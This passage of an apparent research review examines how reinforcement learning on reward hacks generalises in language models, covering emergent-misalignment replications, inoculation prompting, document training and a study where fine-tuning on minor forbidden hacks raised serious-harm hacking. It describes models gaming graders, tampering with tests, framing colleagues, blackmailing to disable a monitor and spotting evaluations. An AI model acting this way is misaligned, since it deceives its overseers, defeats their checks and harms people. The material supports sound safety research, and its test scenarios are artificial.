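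When the researchers introduced the prompt partway through training, reward and hacking both dropped, then soon rose again. After about 50 further training steps, the model hacked slightly more on *ImpossibleBench* than before, and its scores on the misalignment tests had hardly changed. The models never mentioned the prohibition in the transcripts. The temporary drop suggests that the prompt affected the model at first, and that RL then taught it to ignore the prompt. But this was a short test on a model that already hacked heavily, and the result might differ for a model that had to break the rule from its first hack onwards.

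These results are good evidence that this training didn't give the models a malicious character. They are much weaker evidence against reward-seeking, because a model that acts only to raise its score gains nothing by lying or sabotage when it isn't being scored. The researchers saw almost no bad behaviour in tests "without clear or at least guessable rewards", as one would also expect from a reward-seeker. In a comment on the post, a contributor to OpenAI's research on how models reason about oversight described a model that seemed quite reward-seeking but showed no misaligned behaviour on two of the same tests. That model rarely hacked successfully in training.

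The failed prohibition is similarly ambiguous. A model that keeps hacking after a developer forbids it may put the grader ahead of the developer, or it may have a strong habit that RL has just strengthened again.

### Could a reward-seeking model produce the same pattern?

The inference to a toolkit relies mostly on the places where the models failed to hack. A model can fail because it doesn't notice an opportunity or because it notices and declines. If $e$ is the chance that it finds an exploit and $u$ is the chance that it uses one it has found, its hacking rate is

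$$h = e\,u$$

A model that finds the opportunity 5% of the time and always takes it ($e = 0.05$, $u = 1$) has the same 5% rate as a model that always finds it and takes it 5% of the time ($e = 1$, $u = 0.05$), but the second is far less willing to take unearned reward. By Yudelson and Ivanov's account, their models were more like the first on the maze and number-guessing tests, because they rarely found the opportunity and generally took it when they did. The low rates there therefore reflect a lack of searching rather than reluctance, and the disagreement is over why the models didn't search more.

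One possible reason is that searching had a cost. The researchers applied a slight penalty for long outputs during training, and they suggest that this may have discouraged exploration. A reward-seeking model should search only when

$$q\,g > c$$

where $q$ is the chance that a search turns up an exploit, $g$ is the extra reward it would bring and $c$ is the cost of the extra output. If $q$ is 0.05 and $g$ is 0.5, a penalty worth more than 0.025 is enough to make searching a bad bet. A model trained under these conditions might try the obvious exploit and then give up because that had usually earned the most.

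However, the models did keep trying in training, where the length penalty also applied. When one strategy failed, they tried others until something worked. On unfamiliar tasks, they tended to stop after the first attempt. A length penalty alone doesn't explain this difference, which fits a model that has learned where persistence leads to reward. That is a fairly specific lesson and closer to the toolkit view. But a reward-seeker with poor judgement about unfamiliar tasks could behave the same way, since it would underestimate $q$.

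The second possibility is that the models weren't skilled enough. Some misread what a task would reward, and a model that can't work out where reward comes from will struggle to pursue it competently. Yudelson and Ivanov accept that part of the gap is probably due to capability, because general reward-seeking would have earned a lot in their training. They are still fairly sure that the models didn't learn a general drive for reward. Their evidence supports ruling out a strong, competent drive, but it is less convincing against a weak or clumsy one.

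Too little training could also produce this pattern. If reasoning about the grader spreads slowly at first, a model whose training stopped early would have learned many specific exploits and only the beginnings of something more general. The researchers say that a longer or better-tuned run might have produced more consistent reward-seeking, and the difficulties with Kimi make this plausible for that model. This explanation is harder to test than the others, because someone who believes in reward-seeking can always argue that the model needed more training. It would be more persuasive if versions of a model saved during training transferred steadily better to unfamiliar tasks, since GPT-OSS and Kimi would then be at different stages of the same process.

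Finally, almost all the training tasks were about software, and the models hacked much more often on software tasks than on others. This might only mean that their exploits suited software, but it could also mean that the models seek reward only when coding. The gains on the non-software part of *School of Reward Hacks* show that some of the effect spread beyond software.

Yudelson and Ivanov compared their trained models with untrained ones, not with a model trained on secured graders, which is a problem for both views because some of the increase in hacking may come from RL in general. The missing comparison would also help interpret the failures, since a model that had learned from honest tasks to search its surroundings thoroughly might do better on the maze than the hackers did.

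A better test of the toolkit view would make the opportunity obvious, so that $e$ is close to one, and place it in a setting unlike the training tasks. It would also vary what the grader rewards, since only a reward-seeker should change its behaviour to match. Yudelson and Ivanov's tests mostly varied the task and left the model to find out how the score worked, so it is hard to tell whether a model had no interest in reward or failed to find it. The grader gap avoids that difficulty. Højmark and colleagues measured it in reward hackers that Redwood Research had built from the same two base models and found that it was larger than in the originals, which the toolkit view does not by itself predict.

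## The view that learning to hack changes the model's character

Training on hacks might also teach a model what sort of assistant it is. The text a model learns from before RL describes many people and machines that cheat, and these cheats also tend to lie, hide what they did and put themselves first. If training makes the model cheat, it may start to act like those characters in other ways. It would then take unearned reward more often, but only because a dishonest assistant does this among many other things.

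### Why cheating on a test could affect anything else

A language model starts out able to imitate many kinds of author, and later training narrows it down to one character, a helpful assistant. Each training example is then a bit of evidence about who that character is. Suppose the assistant might be honest ($G$) or dishonest ($B$), and training makes the model produce a hack $h$. Bayes' rule gives the new odds that the assistant is dishonest:

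$$\frac{P(B\mid h)}{P(G\mid h)} = \frac{P(h\mid B)}{P(h\mid G)}\cdot\frac{P(B)}{P(G)}$$

If the odds that an assistant is dishonest start at 1 to 99, and a dishonest assistant is 20 times as likely to rig a test as an honest one, a single rigged test raises the probability of dishonesty from 1% to about 17%. A model in training doesn't do this calculation explicitly. But training that makes hacks more likely should strengthen whatever in the model already tended to produce them, which pushes the model in the same direction.

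These invented numbers illustrate why it matters that a hack is harmless. An honest assistant that takes requests literally might well pad a winter poem. If a dishonest assistant is only twice as likely to do so, one padded poem raises the chance that the assistant is dishonest from 1% to about 2%. Thousands of padded poems would add up to strong evidence of dishonesty if nothing else explained them, but literal-mindedness explains thousands as well as it explains one. So this view predicts a weaker effect from harmless hacks than from hacks that the model already treats as cheating.

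This view also predicts that a model with a dishonest character might enter full marks for work it hasn't done when it records its own mark in the bookkeeping task. It might also hide a mistake from the client when no mark is at stake, which a model that only seeks reward has no reason to do.

The best evidence that training can shift a model's character like this comes from training on bad advice rather than on hacking. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on wrong answers in areas such as health, law and car maintenance. The models then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while models fine-tuned on correct answers did not. For example, one model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

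To find what had changed inside the model, the researchers then used a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a network's internal activity into a large number of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They compared the activity before and after fine-tuning and found ten features that strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The most important was a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. This is causal evidence that a fairly general representation of a bad character, which the model had before fine-tuning, produces at least some of the bad behaviour.

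RL had a similar effect. When Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for wrong answers, it became broadly misaligned. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on another persona, such as a "bad boy". A reward contains far less information than example answers, so the researchers suggest that training may easily reach broad misalignment because the model already represents it.

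They found a milder effect from reward hacking on real coding tasks, which increased deception and sabotage of oversight but didn't produce broad misalignment. Both behaviours are close to cheating, so the change looks more like a loss of honesty than a turn towards malice. This may matter more than bank robberies for the question of unearned reward, because a model readier to deceive and undermine oversight might also be readier to falsify the evidence a grader reads.

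### The UK AI Security Institute's replication

Two studies have tried to replicate *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025). According to both, it found that models that learned to hack Anthropic's coding environments became misaligned in general, and that telling the models during training that hacking was acceptable largely prevented this. Outside researchers can't retrain Anthropic's model Claude or use the company's training environments, so the UK government's AI Security Institute rebuilt the experiment with open models and tools in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

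The institute's researchers used four models: two sizes of Olmo 3, whose developers publish every stage of its training, and two sizes of GPT-OSS. They trained them with RL on difficult programming problems whose tests had three known weaknesses. A model could make any answer count as correct, end the program before the tests ran, or alter the test report. The models learned about these weaknesses in one of two ways:

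- In the *prompted* setting, the instructions for each task described the hacks and told the model not to use them.
- In the *document-trained* setting, the researchers fine-tuned the model on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts about the hacks. The instructions during RL then didn't mention them.

The researchers also ran a no-hack baseline, the same RL on problems with the weaknesses removed.

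Their misalignment score started as an average of six tests from the Anthropic study. They dropped two that didn't suit open models and replaced the judges with a single stricter one, because the old judges had counted confused or evasive answers as misaligned. Two of the remaining four tests put the model in a story where it has something to gain. In *Frame Colleague*, the model is an assistant at a trading firm and learns that the firm will expand its AI trading programme if one more human manager breaks the rules. The test measures how often the model invents a violation. In *Monitor Disruption*, the model learns that a new system will soon be able to detect misaligned AI, and it has information it could use for blackmail to stop the system. The other two mostly ask the model about its views and goals.

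The table gives the results the researchers listed for runs that learned to hack. The combined setting resulted from a configuration error that gave document-trained models the prompts as well.

| Setting | Model | Average misalignment | Frame Colleague | Monitor Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Olmo 7B, no drift penalty | 4.0% | 18% | 1% |
| Prompted | Olmo 7B, drift penalty | 4.3% | 18% | 2% |
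| Prompted | GPT-OSS 20B | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |
| Prompted | Olmo 32B | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| Document-trained | Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Document-trained | Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Document-trained | Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Document-trained | Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |
| Combined | Olmo 7B, run 1 | 10.1% | 44% | 2% |
| Combined | Olmo 7B, run 2 | 14.8% | 71% | 3% |
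| Combined | GPT-OSS 20B | 2.3% | 0% | 14% |
| Combined | Olmo 32B | 5.6% | 16% | 3% |

The averages run from about 2% to 15%, and most of the rise in the Olmo models comes from *Frame Colleague*. In the most misaligned run, the model framed its colleague 71% of the time and scored 3% on *Monitor Disruption*. A model with a generally bad character should do badly on most tests, but this one did badly mainly on one. The averages also understate misalignment on the four remaining tests, because they match a sum divided by six, as if the two dropped tests had scored zero. Divided by four, the top run's average is about 22%.

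In the prompted setting, most models framed colleagues or disrupted monitoring more often than baseline models, which had the same RL without the weaknesses, though the rise was minimal for the larger GPT-OSS. In the document-trained setting, Olmo 32B was significantly worse than its baseline. The result for Olmo 7B is less clear, despite its higher scores, because its baseline also became more misaligned. Neither GPT-OSS model learned to hack from documents alone. In the combined setting, the larger GPT-OSS became significantly less misaligned.

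To judge whether such numbers are small, the researchers also fine-tuned Olmo 32B on insecure code, the first and best-known method of producing emergent misalignment. This raised its average by about 4 points, which is in the same range as the effect of hacking on Olmo models. These tests may therefore detect little misalignment in open models of this size.

The way a model hacks also seems to matter. The researchers sometimes added a penalty for drifting away from the original model's behaviour. Models trained with a high penalty tended to write reasoning about an honest solution and then hack anyway, and they showed less misalignment than models that reasoned openly about the hack. The researchers suggest that these models may have just memorised what to do. A reader of the post deleted the reasoning of one of the released models, and it still hacked in 20 out of 20 attempts. If a hack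 is memorised, it is poor evidence about the model's character, so it makes sense that learning it would affect other behaviour less. However, the comparison rests on very few runs, and a model that hides its reasoning about hacks may also hide signs of misalignment.

The researchers describe emergent misalignment, at a very high level, as a model going from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". This requires the model to see the hack as bad and to see itself as the one doing it. They think open models may fail to meet both conditions, since many can't reliably say which model they are. They also suspect that three hacks are too easy to memorise, and that a wider variety would produce a general hacking tendency and more misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no broad misalignment after RL-only training on a wide variety of hacks, and they considered the opposite explanation.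 A model trained on a few repeated hacks might come to see itself as "a reward hacker", while varied tasks would just teach it a variety of methods. Neither group tested its idea by varying only the number of hacks.

### Giving a model permission to hack

If a hack changes a model's character because it is evidence of dishonesty, giving the model a good reason to hack should prevent the change. Inoculation prompting is based on this idea. An honest assistant with permission to hack is about as likely to do so as a dishonest one, so the ratio in the formula above is close to one and the odds barely change.

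In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) used supervised fine-tuning on three kinds of data that cause emergent misalignment, adding an instruction that told the model it was a malicious, evil assistant. When tested without the instruction, these models showed much less misalignment than models trained on the same data without it, though they still showed the narrow behaviour on inputs like those in the training data. The misalignment was presumably lower because the instruction already accounted for the bad examples.

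Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested the method on reward hacking. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that a correct program would fail. The model could pass by ending the program early or returning the expected answers directly, and its instructions described both hacks. Some runs added one of two inoculation prompts. One said the only goal was to get past the grading script. The other asked the model to hack whenever it could, because this would help the developers find weak spots, and called hacking aligned behaviour in this case. As a control, the researchers trained models on a patched version of the problems in which neither hack worked.

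The misalignment score was the average of ten scores: *Monitor Disruption*, *Frame Colleague* and eight ratings from Petri, the automated auditing tool. The Petri ratings cover faults such as deceiving a user or cooperating with misuse. Each condition had four or five separate RL runs.

Models that learned to hack without an inoculation prompt became more misaligned as their hacking increased. Models given an inoculation prompt also learned to hack, but their misalignment was very similar to that of models that never did. The character view predicts this result, because the hacks and the problems were the same and the main difference was what the instructions implied about a model that used the hacks.

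The misalignment that inoculation prevented was not large, however. Excluding *Monitor Disruption*, the original Llama scored 0.265 and the hackers trained without inoculation averaged 0.298. Much of the hackers' score therefore reflects faults that Llama already had.

### Why the replications disagree about inoculation

The UK researchers also tried inoculation, but their results went in the opposite direction. They trained Olmo 7B six times, varying its instructions. Some versions permitted or encouraged hacking, others discouraged it, and the rest were neutral or unchanged. All six models learned to hack, and the ones trained with inoculation prompts were the most misaligned on *Monitor Disruption* and *Frame Colleague*.

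The simplest explanation is chance, because each wording had only one run and runs vary a lot. The two document-trained runs of Olmo 7B in the table had identical set-ups, yet one framed its colleague 65% of the time and the other 39%. In the comments on the post, a reader pointed to the low misalignment and wide error bars, and one of the researchers agreed that it was hard to conclude much from the experiment.

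Inoculation may also have had little misalignment to prevent, because these runs used the drift penalty. The researchers' later experiments suggested that the runs would have produced more misalignment without the penalty.

The choice of model could also matter. Inoculation changes what a hack implies about the model, so it can help only if the model would otherwise have taken hacking as a sign of bad character. The UK researchers suggest that weaker open models may not associate hacking with immorality as strongly as Claude does. If so, permission to hack would do little for Olmo 7B and more for the much larger Llama. The two groups also used different tests. Most of the signal in the UK study came from two stories, whereas eight of the ten scores in the Llama study came from Petri's wider range of scenarios.

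Jose and Stastny's result deserves more weight because they repeated each condition, but they used one model and one set of problems. The UK result is too noisy to count as a failed replication of inoculation.

### Hacking without a bad character

If inoculation works as well as it seems to in Llama, a model can hack routinely and otherwise behave about as well as a model that doesn't hack. In that case, hacking doesn't require a bad character, and a rise in unearned reward after training on hacks doesn't show that the model's character has changed. Models can also become broadly misaligned without learning to game anything, as they did in the bad-advice experiments.

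The character view could still explain part of a rise. Researchers could test this by teaching two groups of models the same hacks, one with permission and one without, and then giving both the bookkeeping task. If the models without permission awarded themselves full marks more often, the change in character would have added something to the habit of hacking. Neither replication made this comparison.

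**None of these misalignment tests measures self-assigned reward.** A model that frames a colleague gains influence in a story, and a model that resorts to blackmail avoids being monitored, but neither raises its own score. A few of the Petri scenarios do involve reward hacking, but the judge rates the whole conversation for general faults and the ratings are averaged, so reward hacking can't be seen separately. An inoculated model could therefore pass every one of these tests and still give itself full marks whenever it had the chance, while a model that framed its colleague might score itself honestly.

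The separation may also be less complete than it looks. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) studied models whose fine-tuning had led them to identify as Hitler. One inoculation prompt reduced misaligned answers from 11% to 2% when the models had no system prompt (a developer's standing instructions, placed before the conversation). But under some other system prompts the rate rose to 13%, and when the original inoculation prompt was restored, the models identified as Hitler 90% of the time. Inoculation had tied the behaviour to a context, so it returned in similar contexts.

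*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) examined why some prompts bring a behaviour back after inoculation prompting. Prompts that did so more strongly produced internal activity closer to the activity under the inoculation prompt, and this similarity was a better predictor than similarity in wording. For hacking, the worry is that a coding task resembling training might revive misalignment that a general audit misses. An agent that can edit its own grader is quite likely to be working on such a task.

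### Changing what a model has read about hacking

If a model's existing associations determine what it learns from a hack, changing those associations before RL should change the outcome. Jose and Stastny tried this by fine-tuning Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for AI systems to expose flaws in their developers' tests. They wanted to inoculate the model without controlling the instructions it would see during later training.

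The document training worked by the usual checks. The model spoke well of reward hacking, kept to this view when another model argued against it, and approved of its own hacks more than the original Llama did. But after it learned to hack, it was more misaligned than models that learned to hack without seeing the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models.

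Some of this misalignment came from the documents, before any hacking. Fine-tuning on them raised Llama's score on *Monitor Disruption* from about 0 to about 0.9, and diluting them with ordinary text didn't help. Jose and Stastny can't fully explain the jump, and they note that critics have called this type of test unrealistic. The UK researchers' documents described hacks without endorsing them, but training on these documents alone still made Olmo 32B and the larger GPT-OSS significantly more misaligned, though the two smaller models didn't change.

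The effect of RL is clearer with *Monitor Disruption* excluded. The document-trained Llama scored 0.298 before RL, 0.334 after RL on the patched problems, and 0.432 after learning to hack. The 0.134 rise from learning to hack was about four times the rise in the ordinary Llama. The documents had made the model's character more sensitive to hacking, although they were meant to make it less sensitive.

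Jose and Stastny think the documents may have strengthened the model's existing link between hacking and misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov make a similar suggestion about earlier studies, that training on documents about hacks may lead a model to treat "reward hacking" as a single trait, which it may already associate with a malicious persona. Even a text arguing that hacking is safe has to mention the idea that it is dangerous. One of the invented articles, for example, opens with the CoastRunners boat as a warning about machines that follow their instructions too literally.

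A further experiment, which changed what a model had read about hackers before it learned to hack, gives the strongest support for the character view. The researchers wrote roughly 19,000 documents in which AI systems that hack also tend to be *consequentialists*, who judge actions by their results. Learning to hack didn't change how the ordinary Llama reasoned about ethics, so it had no such association to begin with. When the model was fine-tuned on the documents and then learned to hack, it gave consequentialist answers to moral questions much more often. The documents alone did not have this effect.

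This makes it plausible that real pretraining text has the same influence, and that most of what it contains about hackers is negative. The experiment doesn't show that the influence extends to harmless hacks, because it used tampered programming tests and documents that explicitly mentioned reward hacking. A model that pads a winter poem may not associate the padding with anything about reward hacking in its training text.

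Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) had partial success with documents in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, and the difference in design fits this conclusion. They invented a token (a unit of text) that the model had never seen. They then fine-tuned the model on documents about a special context, marked by that token, in which AI systems behave badly for research purposes. The documents didn't claim that the bad behaviour was good. Next, they trained the model on risky advice inside this context and tested it outside. Misalignment fell from 0.49 to 0.21 on requests for advice and from 0.41 to 0.17 on unrelated tests.

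Ordinary inoculation prompting still did at least as well overall. The method also worked less reliably on smaller and larger models from the same family, and prompts resembling the training context brought back some of the misalignment.

### When the documents describe a model that wants reward

The character a model picks up could be that of an AI that cares about reward, rather than a malicious one. The character view and the reward-seeking view would then be two descriptions of the same change.

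*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Hu, Wright and colleagues, comes close to testing this. The researchers created two sets of invented documents about Claude. In one set, Claude wants above all to maximise its reward and always hacks when it can. In the other, Claude follows the user's intent and never hacks. Both sets discuss reward hacking at length without giving an example of it. The researchers continued the pretraining of several models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks such as writing a review or a social media strategy, and used another model to judge whether they had gamed the request.

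In the largest model, documents about a hacking Claude raised the hacking rate from 4.7% to 9.1%, and documents about an honest Claude lowered it to 3.5%. The share of answers in which the model reasoned about getting reward changed more, rising from 0.5% to 7.3% after the documents about a hacking Claude. It also rose to 2.2% after the documents about an honest Claude, perhaps because some of them said that following the user's intent is the best way to get reward. The documents about a hacking Claude also made a smaller model more deceptive and more inclined to agree with a user's politics.

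These models had only read about hacking, so the result concerns expectations rather than practice. A follow-up experiment added practice, using RL to train models on tasks where hacks scored as well as honest answers. The models had shown very little reward-seeking reasoning after supervised fine-tuning, and some had earlier seen the pro-hacking documents. All the models hacked more, but those that had seen the documents reasoned about reward substantially more often than the others. Supervised fine-tuning had hidden the documents' influence without removing it, and learning to hack made it visible.

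If this holds more widely, what a model learns from a hack depends on how it expects AI systems like itself to behave. A model that expects them to chase reward may learn reward-seeking from a hack, while another model would learn only the hack itself. This might also help explain why the same kind of training gives different results in different models, since their developers begin by training them on different text.

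The study has important limits. It placed up to 150 million tokens of these documents in a block at the end of pretraining, which exaggerates their influence. Some of the pro-hacking documents tied reward-seeking directly to hacking, so it is hard to say whether the models had adopted a character or simply learned that hacking earns reward. The training also made the models less capable.

One of its tests measures a form of reward tampering. The researchers gave models simple programming problems along with the grading code, which had a flaw that let a model replace the test with its own. Training on the pro-hacking documents, which describe a Claude that always hacks, slightly raised the rate at which a model tried this, to 0.09% of cases from 0.02% for a model trained on neither set of documents. Only the model trained on the pro-hacking documents ever succeeded, in 0.03% of cases. The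 standard training developers use to make a model helpful and harmless then reduced the rate to zero or close to it. The researchers didn't run this test on the models that had gone on to practise hacking.

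## Whether training on minor hacks leads to serious ones

Most of the experiments on character taught models to hack and then looked for other kinds of bad behaviour. Another approach is to train a model on hacks that do little damage and then give it the chance to use hacks that do a lot. Isaac Dunn did this in *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises to high-harm reward hacking* (December 2025). Kei Nishimura-Gasparian, who led the 2024 experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo, helped him.

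### Tasks that reward a forbidden action

Dunn had OpenAI's o3 write 8,993 tasks. In each one, a model reads that it is an autonomous agent in RL, what its job is, how the grader will calculate its reward, and which commands it can use. The model replies once with a list of commands and never sees the results.

In one task, a model sends emails to patients, and its reward depends on how likely they are to open them. The subject line with the highest predicted opening rate announces that a genetic test has confirmed Huntington's disease. Half of the recipients have never heard their results, and company policy forbids this subject line, so the model has to break the policy to get the highest reward.

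According to the appendices to Dunn's study, the prompts include the scoring method because a model can't tell which action scores highest without it. Models in real training wouldn't normally have this information, but future models might work it out for themselves, and the prompts stand in for that knowledge. The prompts forbid the hack but don't point it out, so the model has to infer the hack from the commands and documents, some of which are irrelevant.

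The tasks cover five levels of harm:

| Level | Typical damage | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Very minor | Under $5 or five minutes lost | Sending four people a notification they didn't want |
| Minor | $5 to $50, or up to an hour lost | A weather forecast that leaves someone in the rain for 20 minutes |
| Moderate | $100 to $5,000, or up to a week lost | Significant damage to a car |
| Serious | $10,000 to $1,000,000, or weeks to years lost | Forging an eviction notice and using it |
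| Very serious | Death, permanent injury or losses above $1,000,000 | Human trafficking |

Some tasks also include a check that could catch the hack and impose a large penalty.

Each hackable task has a non-hackable twin, in which either the grader is certain to catch the hack or an honest strategy earns more. Three short programs, also written by a language model, check whether each reply earned high reward, whether it involved bad behaviour, and whether the grader caught that behaviour. A reply counts as a successful hack only if it breaks the rules, escapes any penalty and earns the highest reward.

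### What the training examples taught

Dunn fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. For each training set, he sampled 750 low-harm tasks and paired each task with one answer that earned the highest possible reward. The answer was a hack on hackable tasks and honest work on the others. The models saw each example once. The answers contained only commands, so the models had no reasoning to imitate, and they wrote none when Dunn tested them. The training data also included about 10,000 simple additions. Dunn assumed these made little difference but didn't check.

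Because the training included honest answers to non-hackable tasks, a model couldn't fit all the examples by learning to break the rules on every prompt of this kind. Doing whatever scores highest does fit them all, so the training taught models to maximise reward, with hacking as one way to do it. This makes the study more relevant to reward-seeking than training on hacks alone, but it also means that a rise in hacking can't be attributed to the hacks alone.

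A model could also have fitted the examples without considering the reward. The non-hackable tasks went through an extra round of editing, which may have left small differences in wording that a model could use to tell when to hack and when to work honestly. A language model adjusted the formatting of the edited tasks to match the originals, but Dunn hasn't ruled out other differences. Any such clue would also have worked in the test tasks, since the same process produced them.

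In a control for part of this, reported in the appendices, Dunn fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini only on non-hackable tasks, and it then hacked less than the original model. So practice with the task format doesn't raise hacking by itself, at least in the smaller model. The result could have been different, since honest examples had raised hacking in most settings in the 2024 expert-iteration study's separate imitation experiments.

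The control trained GPT-4.1-mini on honest answers to non-hackable tasks. Those answers also earn the highest reward, so the model could have learned either to be honest or to maximise reward. If it had learned to maximise reward, it should have hacked more on tasks where hacking raised its reward, but it hacked less. The hacks in the main training set were therefore probably needed to teach the model to put reward before the rules.

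Dunn doesn't report this control for GPT-4.1, which showed the larger effects. The result would probably be in the same direction, but without the control we can't say how much of GPT-4.1's change came from the hacks in its training data.

### How much serious hacking increased

After training on low-harm tasks, about half of which had a check, GPT-4.1 successfully hacked 78% of the hackable serious-harm tasks that included a check, up from 28%.

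Dunn tested each model on about 600 tasks of each type, half of them hackable, so the sampling error is about 5 points either way for each rate. That is too small for the choice of test tasks to explain the rise. Repeating the same training might have given a somewhat different rate, and the error bars don't cover that variation.

GPT-4.1's rate of successful hacking also rose from 23% to 50% on serious tasks where the hack had to get past a check, even though no task in that training set had included a check. The original model's rate was 28% in the first comparison and 23% in the second, although the test tasks are described the same way. A 5-point gap between two samples of 300 is unremarkable, so small differences in these results shouldn't be given much weight.

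GPT-4.1-mini showed a smaller increase on serious tasks when some of its training tasks had included checks. When none had, it showed no significant increase on serious tasks with a check. Dunn treats this as weak evidence that larger models generalise more from minor hacks, because it compares only two models from one developer and the smaller one may have been worse at the task. To get past a check, a model has to work out more steps at once without writing any reasoning, and GPT-4.1-mini may have failed at that more often.

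The main result has the same problem as Yudelson and Ivanov's maze and number-guessing tests, because GPT-4.1 might have missed some hacks before fine-tuning that it would have used if it had found them. Fine-tuning on 750 worked answers gave it a lot of practice at spotting which combination of commands raises the score, so part of the 50-point rise may reflect skill rather than willingness. The control with GPT-4.1-mini doesn't settle this, because honest examples give practice with the commands but not with finding hacks.

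Greater skill at finding hacks is unlikely to explain the whole rise, though. The prompts forbid the hacks, so a model that only got better at finding them would still have to decide to break the rules. The untrained GPT-4.1 presumably saw and rejected at least some of the hacks. When Dunn asked it to reason before answering, it wrote in one reply that the procedures prohibited an action the reward seemed to encourage, and that the task looked designed to test whether it would follow the rules.

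### What the human checks found

These results depend on whether o3's tasks work as intended. Dunn hired two contractors, who checked 50 randomly chosen tasks, 25 of each type, for possible hacks and for errors in the programs that grade the replies.

Twenty-two of the 25 hackable tasks passed. All 25 contained a hack that a model could carry out, so the three failures came from serious errors in the judging programs. Of the 25 tasks meant to be non-hackable, 17 could not be hacked, three could, and five were ambiguous. One of the 17 had a serious error in its programs, so 16 (64%) passed. Another 30 of the 50 tasks had at least one minor error, such as a program that gave the wrong answer in an uncommon case.

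The hackable tasks are sound enough to support the main result. If 12% of them are faulty, each measured rate could be off by up to 12 points. Dunn compares the effects with this figure, but a rise is the difference between two rates, which could be wrong in opposite directions, so it could be off by up to 24 points. Even then, a measured rise of 50 points would leave a real increase of 26, while the 27-point rise on tasks with an unfamiliar check would shrink to 3. This would require the faulty programs to miss the original model's hacks and count hacks the trained model never carried out. It's much more likely that they made similar mistakes about both models.

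The contractors also rated how harmful the hacks were on a scale from 1 to 5. The tasks meant to be very minor averaged 2.2, and those meant to be very serious averaged 4.1. The contractors found an unambiguous hack in 14 of the tasks meant to be very minor, and rated four of these in the lowest band, seven in the next, two in the middle and one in the serious band. Dunn used a language model to filter the training tasks for harm, but among the few that the contractors had also rated, this lowered the average only to 2.0. He therefore describes the experiment as a step from minor to serious harm.

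That is still a large step, but minor hacks aren't necessarily harmless. Padding a winter poem hurts nobody and breaks no stated rule, whereas Dunn's training hacks typically wasted a little of somebody's time or money and always broke a rule the model had just read. On the character view, this difference should matter. The rise to 78% is strong evidence about training on small acts of forbidden cheating, but weaker evidence about training on harmless ones.

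### Reward tracking or bad behaviour everywhere

Only the non-hackable tasks can show whether the trained GPT-4.1 does whatever scores highest or behaves badly everywhere, but more than a third of those the contractors checked failed the check.

Suppose a share $a$ of the non-hackable tasks is sound, and a model gives the best honest answer on a share $t$ of the sound ones. The measured rate of honest behaviour is then

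$$m = a\,t + (1-a)\,e$$

Here $e$ is the share of faulty tasks on which the programs record an honest answer, whether or not that record is correct. In the worst case, $e$ could be anything from 0 to 1.

A perfect reward tracker has $t = 1$. With $a = 0.64$, its measured rate could be as low as 64%, because it may hack the tasks that turn out to be hackable, and the programs would count this against it. A model that misbehaves everywhere has $t = 0$, and its measured rate could be as high as 36% if the programs wrongly approved its replies on all the faulty tasks. These two rates are still 28 points apart, but real models fall in between, where the measurement is much less informative. For example, a measured rate of 50% could come from a model that is honest on anywhere from 22% to 78% of the sound tasks.

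The share of sound tasks is also uncertain because it comes from only 25 tasks. The 95% confidence interval is about 45% to 80%.

| Share of tasks that are sound | Lowest measured honesty of a perfect reward tracker | Highest measured honesty of a model that always misbehaves |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 20% |
| 64% | 64% | 36% |
| 45% | 45% | 55% |

At the bottom of the range, the model that always misbehaves could look more honest than the perfect reward tracker. This worst case is extreme, and Dunn points out that a program with a bug may still give the right answer most of the time. But if the programs go wrong more often for one type of model than the other, a comparison of the two will be biased by an unknown amount.

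When measuring honesty, the programs count only the honest answer with the highest reward, so a model that works honestly but misses a step fails along with a model that cheats. A low score on non-hackable tasks can therefore come from a lack of skill.

Dunn concludes that the trained models did not misbehave across the board on the non-hackable tasks, and argues that emergent misalignment is therefore unlikely to explain all of the increase in hacking. This seems right, since a model with a generally bad character would have little reason to work honestly on tasks that differ from the hackable ones by a few edits. But the evidence depends on the weaker half of the dataset, and it doesn't distinguish a model that tracks reward from one that has learned to spot the edits.

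### Could the models have been playing a part?

The prompts tell the model that it is in RL, explain exactly how it can earn points and supply the tools for the hack. A model might hack because it infers that it is supposed to play an AI that chases reward. Its behaviour would then be weak evidence of what it does in ordinary work.

Dunn anticipates this objection and replies that the model can't hack strategically unless the information is in the prompt, and that the prohibitions keep the scoring rules from reading as instructions. The irrelevant commands and documents also make the hack less conspicuous. He concedes that it remains far more conspicuous than in real training and compares the tools to Chekhov's gun, the principle that a gun in a story must eventually go off. Models have read many stories in which it does, so some of the hacking may be role-play.

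Dunn read samples of the models' reasoning on five of the tasks to see how often they treated the tasks as fiction. He had to ask GPT-4.1 to reason, since it didn't do so in the main experiments.

| Model | Replies read | No sign that it thought the task was simulated | Simulated, but not a test of its behaviour | A test of its behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 25 | 17 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
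| Gemini 3 Pro | 15 | 3 | 4 | 8 |

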